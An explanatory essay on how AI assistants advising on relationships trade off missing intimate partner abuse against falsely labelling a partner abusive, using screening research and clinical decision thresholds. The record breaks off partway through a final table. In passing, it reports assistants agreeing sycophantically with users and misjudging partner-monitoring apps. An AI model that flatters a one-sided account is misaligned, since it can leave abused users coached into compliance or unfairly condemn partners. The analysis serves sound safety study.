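# Missed Abuse and False Labels: Unequal Error Costs When AI Systems Advise on Relationships

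## The question and the two ways to be wrong

People increasingly ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their relationships. Some of these questions involve intimate partner violence (IPV), which in medicine and public health means physical, sexual or psychological abuse, or stalking, by a current or former partner. The person asking may not use that term, or even the word "abuse". An assistant can err by treating an abusive relationship as ordinary or an ordinary one as abusive. The two errors harm different people, and wording that guards against one tends to make the other more likely.

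Suppose a woman writes: "My boyfriend checks my phone and sulks when I see my friends. He says he worries about me. Is this normal?"

An assistant might reassure her that many couples quarrel over phones and friends and that he sounds mostly insecure. It might suggest that she tell him her plans beforehand, text him during the evening and keep a night free for the two of them. This is reasonable advice if he is an anxious man who has looked at her phone twice and felt foolish afterwards. But if he goes through it every night and she has stopped seeing most of her friends to keep the peace, she is living with something closer to coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that takes away a partner's freedom of action. The assistant has then coached her in keeping his rules. She bears most of the harm, since she may now stop asking, but any children in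 the home are harmed too. If a friend raises the matter next month, she will already have an outside opinion that he is mostly insecure.

Or the assistant might call his behaviour coercive control, dismiss the worry as an excuse and urge her to leave. If he is controlling her, hearing this could matter a great deal, since perhaps nobody has put it to her so plainly before. If he is not, the assistant has condemned him on two sentences of evidence, without hearing his side. The couple may then break up over something a frank talk would have settled, and he may lose her family's good opinion if she repeats the accusation to them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has warned against this kind of reply. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) cites agreeing from a one-sided account that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user as an example of an overconfident verdict.

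Even if an assistant labels the relationship correctly, its advice can hurt her. He checks her phone, so he may read the advice to leave before she has acted on it. Ungless and Sastry (2026), in *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, examined two existing collections of conversations between people and language models. They concluded that the advice people receive while ending a relationship puts them at risk, particularly where the relationship involves intimate partner violence (IPV). The assistant therefore has to decide separately what to call the relationship and what to suggest she do next, and it can get one right and the other badly wrong.

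### What a counsellor could find out

A counsellor who heard only those two sentences would not know the answer either. The counsellor's advantage is being able to learn more afterwards.

A couples counsellor can also hear from the boyfriend, but an assistant almost always has only one account. In an exception described in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter and her new boyfriend used ChatGPT together to mediate a quarrel. A counsellor who sees the woman alone also hears only her side, but can see whether she laughs or goes quiet as she describes the sulking. An assistant that reads "sulks" can't tell whether she means ten minutes of grumbling or three days of silence unless it asks.

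She also hasn't said whether he has ever hit her, whether she checks his phone too, or whether he started checking hers after an affair or in the first week of the relationship. Her not mentioning violence is only weak evidence that there has been none. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that issues recommendations on preventive medicine, notes in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) that fear, intimidation and lack of support keep people from disclosing abuse unless someone asks directly, and that some don't disclose it even then.

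Without the history, the same act can look harmless or sinister. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports an example similar to the boyfriend's phone-checking. Language models often treated parental control software as inherently legitimate because app stores permit it, and recommended it even though an abuser can install it on a partner's phone without consent. None of the models tested was consistently free of errors.

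A counsellor who misjudges the first session can correct the mistake in the second. An assistant can ask a question back, and some assistants carry information over from earlier conversations, but the woman may read one reply and close the app. Some users have no one else to catch the error. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

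Finally, a counsellor in a private room knows who is listening, but an AI system can't be sure who else will see the conversation. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) advises support services to assume that someone else could be monitoring a survivor's device. Services that run their own online chat can set it to erase the history as soon as the conversation ends, but NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns that most AI tools store what people type into them.

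Partners do sometimes read each other's AI chats. A woman whom Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI* calls Claire opened her boyfriend's ChatGPT account and found many threads about herself. In the latest, he asked how to explain the breakup. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) recounts a similar discovery by a writer in Texas. Neither account describes an abusive relationship, and the discoveries led to hurt feelings and, for Claire, a quicker breakup. With a controlling partner, the consequences could be far worse. The woman in the example volunteers the relevant fact in her first sentence, so an assistant should not overlook it.

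Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*, points out that US statutes forbid federally funded victim services from sharing identifying information without a survivor's written consent, but most widely available chatbots aren't bound by those rules. A record of a survivor's chat could come up in a later court case.

### How many people ask

People take these questions to assistants anyway. Therapy costs money, and a question such as "am I the problem?" is embarrassing to ask a friend. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* gives both reasons, along with the appeal of an immediate answer.

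The best recent survey for this purpose is a US one, reported in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). In May 2026, 27% of adult internet users had used an AI system for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. That group is broad, because it includes people who used AI to amuse themselves. Within it, 38% had sought advice on personal matters like relationships, friendships or life choices, and 29% said they had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships. So roughly 8% of adult internet users have discussed relationship problems with an AI system. The share who discussed problems with a partner must be somewhat lower, because "personal relationships" also includes those with family and flatmates.

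In the same survey, 39% of these users had told AI things they would not tell other people, although only 31% had complete trust or a lot of trust that their conversations were private.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The share fell with age, from 20% of those under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Much of the gap between that figure and Pew's 20% is probably due to how the questions were worded and who answered them.

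Percentages from the companies' own logs are much smaller because they count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total. Newsday reported that a wider category at OpenAI, which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, had reached 9% of ChatGPT messages by June 2026. These figures are compatible with the higher ones because a person who uses an assistant every day for work may ask about a boyfriend only once, though that conversation may matter more to her than all the others.

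None of these figures separates out questions about possible abuse. They show that the woman's message is of a common type, but not how often the man in such a message is dangerous.

### Counting the two errors

Medicine has terms for the two mistakes, developed for tests that sort people into two groups. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, tried a four-question test for IPV on 232 women in general practice waiting rooms in east London. HARK stands for humiliation, afraid, rape and kick. Each woman was asked whether, within the last year, a partner or ex-partner had humiliated or otherwise emotionally abused her, whether she had been afraid of him, whether he had forced her into sexual activity, and whether he had physically hurt her. The test flagged any woman who answered "yes" to at least one question.

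To measure how often the four questions gave the wrong answer, the researchers compared them with the Composite Abuse Scale, a 30-item questionnaire that every woman also completed. They used it as the reference standard, meaning they treated its result as the truth. By that standard, 53 of the women, or 23%, had suffered abuse in the past year. HARK flagged 81% of them and correctly left 95% of the other women unflagged. Because the sample included so few abused women, the 81% is fairly uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

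A test's sensitivity is the share of abusive cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-abusive cases it does not flag. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force rounds HARK's sensitivity to 80% and its specificity to 95%, then applies them to 100,000 women, 15% of whom have suffered abuse in the past year. Studies of American primary care have found similar rates. The table gives the result.

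| HARK result | Abuse in the past year (15,000 women) | No abuse in the past year (85,000 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,000 correctly found | 4,250 **false labels** |
| Not flagged | 3,000 cases of **missed abuse** | 80,750 correctly cleared |
| Share correct | **Sensitivity**: 12,000 ÷ 15,000 = 80% | **Specificity**: 80,750 ÷ 85,000 = 95% |

(The Task Force's published statement gives 81,000 true positives for this group. That must be a slip, since only 15,000 of the women had suffered abuse; the numbers in the table follow from the stated rates.)

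Missed abuse is a false negative, in which a woman's relationship is abusive but is treated as if it were not. A false label is a false positive, in which a woman is told her relationship is abusive when it is not. HARK produces more false labels than misses here, even though its specificity is higher than its sensitivity, because far more of the women are not in abusive relationships.

It is easy to reduce either error by allowing more of the other. A test that flagged everybody would miss no abuse but would wrongly label all 85,000 women in the right-hand column. HARK allows a less extreme trade-off. When Sohal and colleagues required two "yes" answers instead of one, specificity rose to 98% but sensitivity fell to 51%. Among the same 100,000 women, the stricter rule would falsely label 2,550 fewer women but miss 4,350 more who had suffered abuse. Whether that is an improvement depends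 on how bad each error is, which the test results don't measure.

An assistant's reply can hint, ask, inform or warn without using the word "abuse" and still make either error. If a woman asks how to keep her jealous boyfriend calm and he is controlling her, a reply that offers tips misses the abuse, however kindly the assistant phrases it. If he is not abusive, a list of "red flags" with a hotline number at the end can work as a false label when she takes it for a diagnosis. The errors depend largely on how she reads the reply, which makes them harder to count than errors on a yes-or-no test.

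The conditions also differ. Sohal and colleagues questioned women in a private room, excluded anyone who had come with another adult, and asked directly about fear. The woman with the phone-checking boyfriend has answered none of the four HARK questions. Her message is closer to an item in the longer questionnaire about a partner who did not let the woman socialise with her female friends, but sulking falls short of forbidding. An assistant would probably learn more by asking her whether she is ever afraid of him than by reasoning about her two sentences.

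A chat usually has no reference standard. Anthropic judged that Claude behaved sycophantically, that is, agreed too readily with the user, in 25% of relationship conversations. This figure measures agreement and cannot be converted into a rate of missed abuse or false labels. Agreeing with a woman who half believes that her boyfriend is only worried may produce a miss, while agreeing with one who is furious with him may produce a false label. To tell which had happened, somebody would have to know what the boyfriend was really like, and the transcript includes no follow-up after the chat ends.

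## Where conflict ends and abuse begins

People who agree on everything that happened in a relationship can still disagree about whether it was abusive, because they define abuse differently. Suppose a year of a couple's life is on film, and the boyfriend never hits or threatens his girlfriend. He reads her phone two or three nights a week. He goes quiet for the evening when she comes home from seeing friends, and she now sees them about half as often as before. She says she isn't afraid of him. An AI reply that called him abusive would be a false label by one definition and correct by another.

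The standard definition of intimate partner violence (IPV) doesn't settle where conflict ends and abuse begins. It includes psychological abuse, so anyone applying it must already know which unkind behavior counts as abuse. Researchers have tried to draw the line by counting particular acts, looking for a pattern of control, or combining the two.

### Counting acts

The sociologist Murray Straus published the Conflict Tactics Scale in 1979, and its revised version is still the most widely used research measure of IPV. *Impact of treatment of ADHD on intimate partner violence (ITAP)*, a plan for a clinical trial, explains the scale's premise that all couples have conflicts, but that coercion, including force, is a harmful way to settle them. The revised scale has 39 items on physical assault, psychological aggression, injury, sexual coercion and negotiation. Researchers ask whether each partner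 has done specific things, such as slapping the other, and how often, so nobody has to decide whether the relationship is abusive.

Many researchers regard the scale as the gold standard, according to *Relationship Health and Intimate Partner Violence in Integrated Primary Care*, so shorter tests are often judged against it. But the trial plan acknowledges that the scale gives no information about the context of an act. The scale also leaves out isolation and intimidation, and can miss a continuing pattern of abuse. The boyfriend on film would score close to zero, while both partners in a couple who scream at each other once a month and laugh about it afterwards would be rated psychologically aggressive.

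The Composite Abuse Scale, the reference standard for the HARK figures, covers a broader range of behavior, including harassment and isolation. Women rate how often a partner did each thing on its list, from never to daily. Researchers must still choose the total score above which a woman counts as abused.

Small changes in wording can also greatly affect survey results. Simmons and Swahnberg (2019), in *Can nonresponse bias and known methodological differences explain the large discrepancies*, compared five Swedish surveys in which the share of women reporting emotional violence by a partner ranged from 11% to 41%, and the share of men from 4% to 37%. The lowest figures came from a questionnaire that asked about degrading treatment "systematically and for a long period". The highest came from one that asked, among other things, whether a partner had been suspicious and jealous or had wanted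 to know where the respondent went. More than a quarter of women and more than a quarter of men said yes to each of those two items, and the researchers note that such feelings can occur in a healthy relationship.

They also describe a test of two versions of the Conflict Tactics Scale. When the items read "my partner slapped me", 40% of men and 33% of women reported partner violence. When the items first asked whether anyone had slapped them, and only then asked who had done it, 24% of men and 39% of women reported it.

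### A pattern of control

Evan Stark, a sociologist and social worker, argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that counting assaults misses the main injury. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, credit Stark with shifting the field's attention to the liberty a controlling partner takes away. On this view, a slap matters largely because it enforces a rule, and a man who never hits his partner can still control his partner's life.

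*Johnson's Differentiation Theory* (Meier, 2015) describes one of Meier's legal clients, herself an attorney, whose husband controlled the smallest details of her day. The only identifiable physical violence was his cornering her, or pinning her to the bed and yelling in her face, though he also coerced her sexually. Someone who counted only assaults might have called the case mild.

Couple therapists interviewed for *Is It Safe Enough?* drew a similar distinction. One spoke of subjecting a partner to a "regime", in which the partner systematically, over time, starts doing things they don't want to do or stops doing things they do want to do. This suggests that, in the film, it matters whether the woman sees her friends half as often because of him or because she has a new job.

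Control is hard to measure. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in 2015. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) added questions about it to its crime survey in 2017, then removed them in 2019 because it was unsure they identified the right people. After years of further testing, ONS (2025) concluded that a short questionnaire couldn't collect everything needed to establish the offence, and that there was no internationally agreed instrument for measuring it.

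### Johnson's typology

By the 1990s, surveys that counted acts had found women hitting men about as often as men hit women, while shelters and courts saw mostly women terrorised by men. The sociologist Michael Johnson proposed in 1995 that both findings were right because they came from different populations. Surveys mostly picked up what Johnson later named situational couple violence, which grows out of particular arguments without a wider pattern of control. Shelters mostly saw "intimate terrorism", which many writers now call coercive controlling violence, where one partner uses violence along with other tactics to dominate the other. Johnson later added violent resistance, in which a controlled partner fights back, and mutual violent control, in which both partners are violent and controlling.

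The four types of partner violence differ in control, not severity. A situational fight can be lethal, and a controlling partner may rarely hit. All four types involve physical violence, so they don't cover a boyfriend who only checks his partner's phone and sulks.

Studies that sort violent couples by degree of control have mostly found the differences Johnson predicted. Controlling partners tend to be violent more often and more severely, and their victims suffer more injury and fear. Most of these studies find more men than women among the controlling partners, though some find similar numbers. The evidence on gender is weaker than the evidence on harm. Hines and Douglas (2019) tested the typology on two samples of men in *An Empirical Test of Johnson's Typology of Intimate Partner Violence*. They objected that its claims about gender rested on samples with data only on women and on victimisation.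 According to *Conceptualizing Johnson's Typology of Intimate Partner Violence in Queer Relationships*, critics also fault the typology for treating heterosexual, cisgender couples as the default.

Meier, a law professor, accepts that some violence is situational, or "conflict run amok", but disputes Johnson's claim that this is by far the more common kind. In most of the studies Johnson used, a partner had to show at least three kinds of controlling behaviour to count as highly controlling. When Frye and colleagues (2006) tested the categories with original data, they required only one. With this lower threshold, 69% of violent couples qualified, which reversed the ranking, and the researchers suggested that situational violence might be the least common type.

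In Johnson's own data, surprisingly many cases among women who had gone to shelters or courts in Pittsburgh in the 1970s were classified as situational. Meier puts the share at almost half in one passage and about 31–32% in another. Johnson's explanation was that situational violence by a man can be severe or frequent enough to frighten a woman into seeking protection. This is plausible, but it means that the label is a poor guide to who is in danger. Couples may also change type. The controlling couples in Frye's data were older, as one would expect if some situational violence develops into control, but only a study following the same couples over time could show that.

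The charge that calling violence "situational" minimises it rests mainly on family court cases. In one case, a judge found that a father had twice assaulted the mother, once by shaking her and throwing her on a bed, and once by pulling her towards him with a dishcloth round her neck. A custody evaluator called this situational couple violence. The court discounted its own findings and awarded joint custody, and the children were later taken from their mother and placed with their father. Meier concedes that the label alone did not produce such outcomes. A handful of chosen cases can't show how common these outcomes are, but they do show how a term for one kind of violence can become a reason to stop worrying about it.

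Meier's other objection applies wherever the cut-off is set. If a man hits a woman who does not hit back, she will probably be afraid of him, and her fear gives him power over her whether or not he sought it. So the typology gives an assistant a good reason to ask about control when a user mentions a shove, but no reason to tell her, before asking, that the shove sounds situational.

### How the definition changes the count

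In the survey figures cited by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, 47% of American women and 44% of men report sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner in their lifetime. The gap between the sexes is wider for severe physical violence (32.5% of women and 24.6% of men), sexual violence (20% and 8%) and stalking (13.5% and 5.2%).

Of those affected, 87% of women and 60% of men report harm to their health or social lives, such as fear, injury or missed work. This means about 41% of all women and 26% of all men have experienced partner violence with such consequences. A man whose girlfriend slapped him once in 1998, and who thought no more of it, is counted among the 44% of men affected but not among the 26%.

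The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has shown how much the total depends on the rule for what counts as abuse. Its figures include abuse by relatives as well as partners. The first two rows below cover the year ending March 2024, and the others cover the following year.

| Who counts as a victim since age 16 | Share of adults in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Anyone reporting one or more listed behaviours | 26.1% |
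| Anyone reporting two or more | 19.6% |
| Those with medium or higher numbers of behaviours and impacts | 8.5% |
| Those with higher numbers only | 1.8% |

The choice of rule alone can create errors. A test that flags everyone who has experienced at least one listed behaviour would flag 261 of 1,000 adults. Under the first rule, it makes no errors. Under the second, only 196 of those people are victims, so the same test falsely labels the other 65, a quarter of those it flagged.

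ONS used the lowest threshold, a single reported behaviour, for its headline figure. It did so because the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 covers a single incident, and because nearly one in five people who reported just one behaviour reported sexual assault or physical abuse. It accepted that some of the people it counted would not legally be victims. Women's Aid, a charity for abused women, objected that publishing prevalence without impact misrepresented abuse and understated the difference between the sexes. The objection has some merit, since the gap between women and men widened as ONS raised the number of behaviours required. ONS has since combined behaviours with impacts, as shown in the last two rows of the table, and found more women than men in the upper groups.

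Even a fixed rule leaves some doubt. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) reports that the share of adults abused in the past year rose from 7.8% to 9.6%. The statisticians think part of the rise is real but that changes to the questionnaire may have affected its size.

### Hard cases

Most people agree about a beating. The definitions come apart on milder cases, where one further fact will often decide the matter.

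Some couples shout at each other about money every few weeks. An act count marks both partners as aggressive, while Johnson's scheme doesn't cover them. If a neighbour calls the police, officers may record a domestic abuse-related incident even though nobody has committed a crime. The first thing to find out is whether either partner is afraid. If one shouts back but spends the next day watching the other's mood, the conflict is less mutual than the shouting suggests. A lack of fear is reassuring but not conclusive. *The prevalence of intimate partner violence among couples* studied couples signing up for parenting preparation. Fewer than 1% reported that physical violence had made them fear for their safety, yet a substantial proportion of the violence met the threshold for significant effects in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

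Location sharing can be innocent, as when one partner wants to know when to start dinner. Chang and colleagues wrote a less innocent case to test AI models. A woman has refused to share her location, and her boyfriend has told her that if she loved him she would have nothing to hide. She now agrees with him and wants help writing an apology. She has consented, but only under pressure. One way to tell whether the arrangement is mutual is to consider what happens if she switches it off for an evening. It is mutual if he just asks whether her battery died, but he controls it if he stays angry until she switches it back on. A woman who has never dared to switch it off can't say how her partner would react, but her fear of trying is some evidence that she isn't free to stop.

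Jealousy is harder to classify when the jealous partner doesn't impose rules. A husband hates his wife's work parties and says so. She goes anyway, and he is gloomy at breakfast. So many Swedes reported a suspicious and jealous partner that jealousy alone can't be good evidence of abuse unless abuse is extremely common. It would help to know whether she still goes to the parties a year later and, if not, why she stopped.

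One shove in ten years counts in a lifetime tally of acts, and the 2021 Act doesn't require a second incident for behaviour to be abuse. Johnson would probably class the shove as situational. But suppose he shoved her when she said she was leaving, and she has not mentioned leaving since. Then that one shove has acted as a lasting threat. If he shoved her during an argument about a parking space, and she will tell the story at dinner in front of him, it probably has not had that effect.

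Limiting a partner's access to money is on the Task Force's list of coercive tactics. Yet a wife who takes her husband's bank card after he gambles away the rent may be protecting them both, perhaps at his request. It matters whether he can see the accounts and buy his own lunch, and above all what happens when he asks for the card back. If they talk about it and agree on a date to return it, the arrangement is a safeguard. If he is still begging for bus fare two years after his last bet, she is controlling him, even though she began for a good reason.

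After a quarrel, some people stop talking to calm down, because they would otherwise say something cruel, while others do it to punish their partner until they get their way. The two can look the same from outside, but what ends the silence usually tells them apart. If his silence lifts only when she cancels the weekend with her sister, he is enforcing a rule, whereas a bad mood would lift by morning whatever she did. An assistant would learn a good deal about the boyfriend who "sulks" by asking what ends his silence.

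### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists have been broadening their concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma. They have extended these concepts to new kinds of conduct, as when "abuse" came to include emotional abuse, and to milder instances of the old kinds. Haslam saw benefits in this but feared that people would come to see themselves as more damaged and treat others as offenders over smaller things.

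The crime survey's new questions deliberately include kinds of abuse that the old ones left out. For the same year, ONS obtained 26.1% with the new questions and 20.5% with the old, but it advises against comparing the figures directly because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

Defenders of the broader concept reply that people need words for what is happening to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it an injustice when a society lacks the shared concepts some of its members need to understand their own experience. Chang and colleagues apply this to the woman writing the apology. Without the idea of control, she can describe the situation only in her boyfriend's terms, and in those terms she did wrong by wanting some space. They add that people usually start looking for help once they have defined their situation as abuse.

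These positions conflict less than they seem to. Fricker's argument supports having a name for the conduct, while much of Haslam's worry is about the consequences of calling it "abuse", a word that gets much of its force from cases of battering. An assistant can tell the woman that her boyfriend is monitoring her and that she is entitled to refuse, without deciding whether he is an abuser. This gives her most of what Fricker's argument supports, but it may not be enough, because some women need the word "abuse" before a friend or a court will take them seriously.

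### Do people agree?

Partners often disagree even about what happened. Schafer, Caetano and Clark (1998) interviewed both members of more than 1,600 US couples. At least one partner reported that the man had been violent in the past year in about 14% of the couples, but both partners reported it in only about 5%.

Victims and researchers can agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was abuse. Simmons and Swahnberg dropped a question about mild violence, such as slapping or holding someone firmly, because many people who had experienced it did not consider it abusive. Some were presumably right about their own relationships, while others may have grown used to something they should not have to accept. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from these answers.

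Specialists also disagree. ONS asked users of its statistics, mostly from charities, universities and government, whether its new questions accurately captured victims' experiences. Of the 13 who answered, seven agreed and five disagreed. The sample is tiny, but these people work with the subject. AI models also give conflicting judgments of the same posts.

People agree more often when they share a rule. Richard Heyman and Amy Slep wrote detailed criteria for family maltreatment that specify both the act and the harm required, and tested them in US military family services. Local staff using the criteria reached the same decision as expert reviewers in roughly nine cases out of ten. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still draw the line in the wrong place. The staff had also investigated each case, and little is known about how often a survivor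 and a specialist would agree about two sentences typed into a chat.

Much of the disagreement about a particular couple is therefore about facts, such as how often he checks, whether she is afraid, and what happens when she says no. An assistant can ask about these, and the answers will often bring people with different definitions to the same view. People must still choose where to draw the line, which means deciding how much lost freedom is too much, whether one act is enough, and whether it matters that he never meant to control her. Research on which patterns tend to precede injury should inform that choice but can't settle it. The couple on film are close to the line. Someone counting assaults would find none, a follower of Stark might see control beginning, and the woman's truthful answers to every question might not settle which of them is right. An assistant's error rate on such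 cases depends on where the line is drawn, so anyone who reports one needs to say where they drew it.

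## How unequal costs set a threshold for each response

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. The same reasoning applies to replying to the woman whose boyfriend checks her phone and sulks. A reply may be right if there is a 10% chance that he is abusive but wrong if the chance is 5%. The probability at which it becomes right is the reply's decision threshold.

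### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to call his phone-checking controlling. He is either abusive or not, and the assistant either calls the phone-checking controlling or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table scores each from 0 to 100 by how well things turn out for the people affected. These scores and all the cost ratios below are illustrative.

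| | He is abusive | He is not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant describes the behaviour as controlling | 38 | 88 |
| The assistant does not | 20 | 90 |

If he is abusive, the description improves the outcome by 18 points. If he isn't, it makes the outcome 2 points worse. Let p be the probability that he is abusive. On average, the description does more good than harm when

p × 18 > (1 − p) × 2

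which means that p must be greater than 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%.

The general rule replaces the two numbers with costs. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, meaning the harm of giving a response when the relationship is not abusive, compared with withholding it. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, meaning the harm of withholding the response when the relationship is abusive, compared with giving it. The response is worth giving when

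p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false label. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false label, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false label is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 90%.

In the table, the description would leave an abused woman 18 points better off, so she loses 18 points if the assistant stays silent. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of treatment in the same way, as the difference between a sick patient's outcome with treatment and without it. An abused woman who hears nothing is 70 points worse off than a woman in the same position whose boyfriend is harmless, but most of that gap would remain even with the description, because it would not end the abuse. Putting 70 into the formula would wrongly lower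 the threshold to under 3%.

A weak response therefore needs stronger evidence of abuse than an effective one with the same drawbacks. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, a risk above 5% would be enough.

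Few people could say how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but they may find it easier to say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one case. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor accepts nine needless biopsies for each useful one, which implies a 10% risk threshold. The assistant's threshold likewise depends on how many women with harmless boyfriends it may tell that phone-checking is controlling in order to tell one woman who needs to hear it. People will choose different numbers, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

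### One threshold for each response

Each response an assistant might give has its own costs, and so its own threshold of evidence. The table orders five responses to the woman's message by how much evidence each needs, from least to most.

| Response | How many times worse it is to withhold it wrongly than to give it wrongly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether she is ever afraid of him | 99 | 1% |
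| Giving a hotline number | 49 | 2% |
| Describing the phone-checking as controlling | 9 | 10% |
| Calling the relationship abusive | 1 | 50% |
| Urging her to leave | 1/9 | 90% |

Suppose her two sentences leave a 15% chance that he is abusive. That is the rate of abuse among women in American primary care, used here only as an example because the right starting figure for people who write to an assistant is a separate problem. A 15% chance meets the thresholds for the first three responses but not the last two. A reply could ask whether she is ever afraid of him, mention a hotline in a sentence, and say that going through a partner's phone against her wishes is controlling. It would not call him an abuser or tell her to leave.

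Suppose she answers all four HARK questions, about humiliation, fear, forced sex and physical harm. If HARK worked as well in a chat as in a private room at a clinic, a "yes" to any of them would raise the chance of abuse to about 74%. That would be high enough for the assistant to call the relationship abusive, although the label would be false for about a quarter of the women who heard it. The chance would still be too low for the assistant to urge her to leave. If she answered "no" to all four, the chance would fall to 3.6%, which is too low for the assistant to describe his behaviour as controlling but still above the 2% needed to give her a hotline number.

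The wording of a response can change its threshold of evidence. "He is controlling you" is a claim about a man the assistant has never heard from. "If you couldn't refuse to hand him the phone, that would be controlling" needs less evidence because the user can judge whether it fits, and she loses little if it doesn't. But the conditional version may also help her less if she is too used to his rules to see that it applies to her.

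Asking carries a small risk. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force warns that when screening happens over a video or phone call, a partner may overhear the answers. A partner who reads her phone could see the question, her answer, and the hotline number. This risk arises mainly when he is abusive, so it reduces the benefit of responding to the women who most need a response. The assistant could first ask whether anyone else reads her messages, though that question would also stay on the screen.

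A hotline number may also do less good than the table implies. Reviewers for the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force found three randomised trials, with 3,759 women in all, that compared screening for partner violence with no screening. Women who screened positive mostly received brief information or a referral. Screening did not significantly reduce violence over 3 to 18 months in any of the trials. Two of the trials reported on harms and found none, though it is unclear how one of them checked. If a hotline number prevents almost no harm, its threshold may not be low even though its cost is. The threshold would be 50% if the benefit were only as large as the cost. The trials could have missed a benefit that is rare or slow to appear, and a woman may be glad to know whom to ring even if the violence continues for now. Still, the 2% threshold in the table depends on a benefit that these trials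 did not find.

### Why urging her to leave needs so much evidence

The other responses mostly give her something to think about. Urging her to leave pushes her towards an act that is hard to undo and can put her in danger, because some abusive partners become more violent when a woman leaves. The advice can therefore do harm even when the assistant is right that he is abusive.

The formula can include this danger. Suppose that if he is abusive and she follows the advice to leave, she gains 10 points compared with staying if she gets away safely and loses 90 if he attacks her for going. If he is not abusive, the couple loses 9 points by ending the relationship. With a 1% chance of an attack, an abused woman who follows the advice gains an average of 9 points, and the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 50%. With a 9% chance, she gains an average of only 1 point, and the threshold is 90%. With a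 10% chance, her average gain is zero, so the advice is not worth giving even if the assistant is certain that he is abusive.

Health economists have studied the same problem in medicine. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes fail. It uses a treatment's chance of success to calculate how likely illness must be to justify the treatment.

If a safety plan cut the chance of an attack from 9% to 1%, it would lower the threshold from 90% to 50%. Suggesting that she speak to a domestic violence advocate before deciding anything therefore needs far less evidence than telling her to leave tonight. Helping a woman who has already decided to leave also needs far less evidence, because she will go whatever the assistant says, and refusing to help her plan would only make leaving more dangerous.

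### When to ask first

A 15% probability is above the 10% threshold for describing his phone-checking as controlling. The assistant doesn't have to say so straight away, though, because it could ask her a question first and decide based on her answer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes this choice for a doctor who can order a test, and derives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth doing because its result could change the decision.

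If the assistant's questions were as accurate as HARK and asking them had no drawbacks, they would be worth asking before it described the phone-checking as controlling when the chance of abuse was between about 0.7% and 35%. Below that range, even a "yes" would leave the chance under 10%, and above it, even four "no" answers would leave it over 10%. Before the assistant called the relationship abusive, the questions would be worth asking when the chance was between about 6% and 83%. The woman's 15% chance falls within both ranges.

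Net benefit, a measure Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), extends the same comparison to a whole group of women. It is the number of people a test correctly flags, minus a deduction for each false alarm, all divided by the number of people tested. The threshold sets the deduction. At 10%, someone is willing to accept nine false alarms for one correct finding, so each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a correct finding. Vickers and colleagues compare this to the exchange rate an importer needs to work out the profit on wine bought in euros and sold in dollars.

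Among the 100,000 women in the earlier HARK table, the test correctly flagged 12,000 who were abused and falsely labelled 4,250 who were not. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is (12,000 − 4,250 ÷ 9) ÷ 100,000, or about 0.115, which is equivalent to finding 11.5 abused women in every 100 women tested with no false labels. Responding to everyone would reach all 15,000 abused women but also the 85,000 others, for a net benefit of about 0.056. The test's advantage over responding to everyone is equivalent to sparing about 54 women in every 100 an unneeded response without missing any more abuse.

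| Threshold | Respond to everyone | Respond to women HARK flags | Respond to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.141** | 0.120 | 0 |
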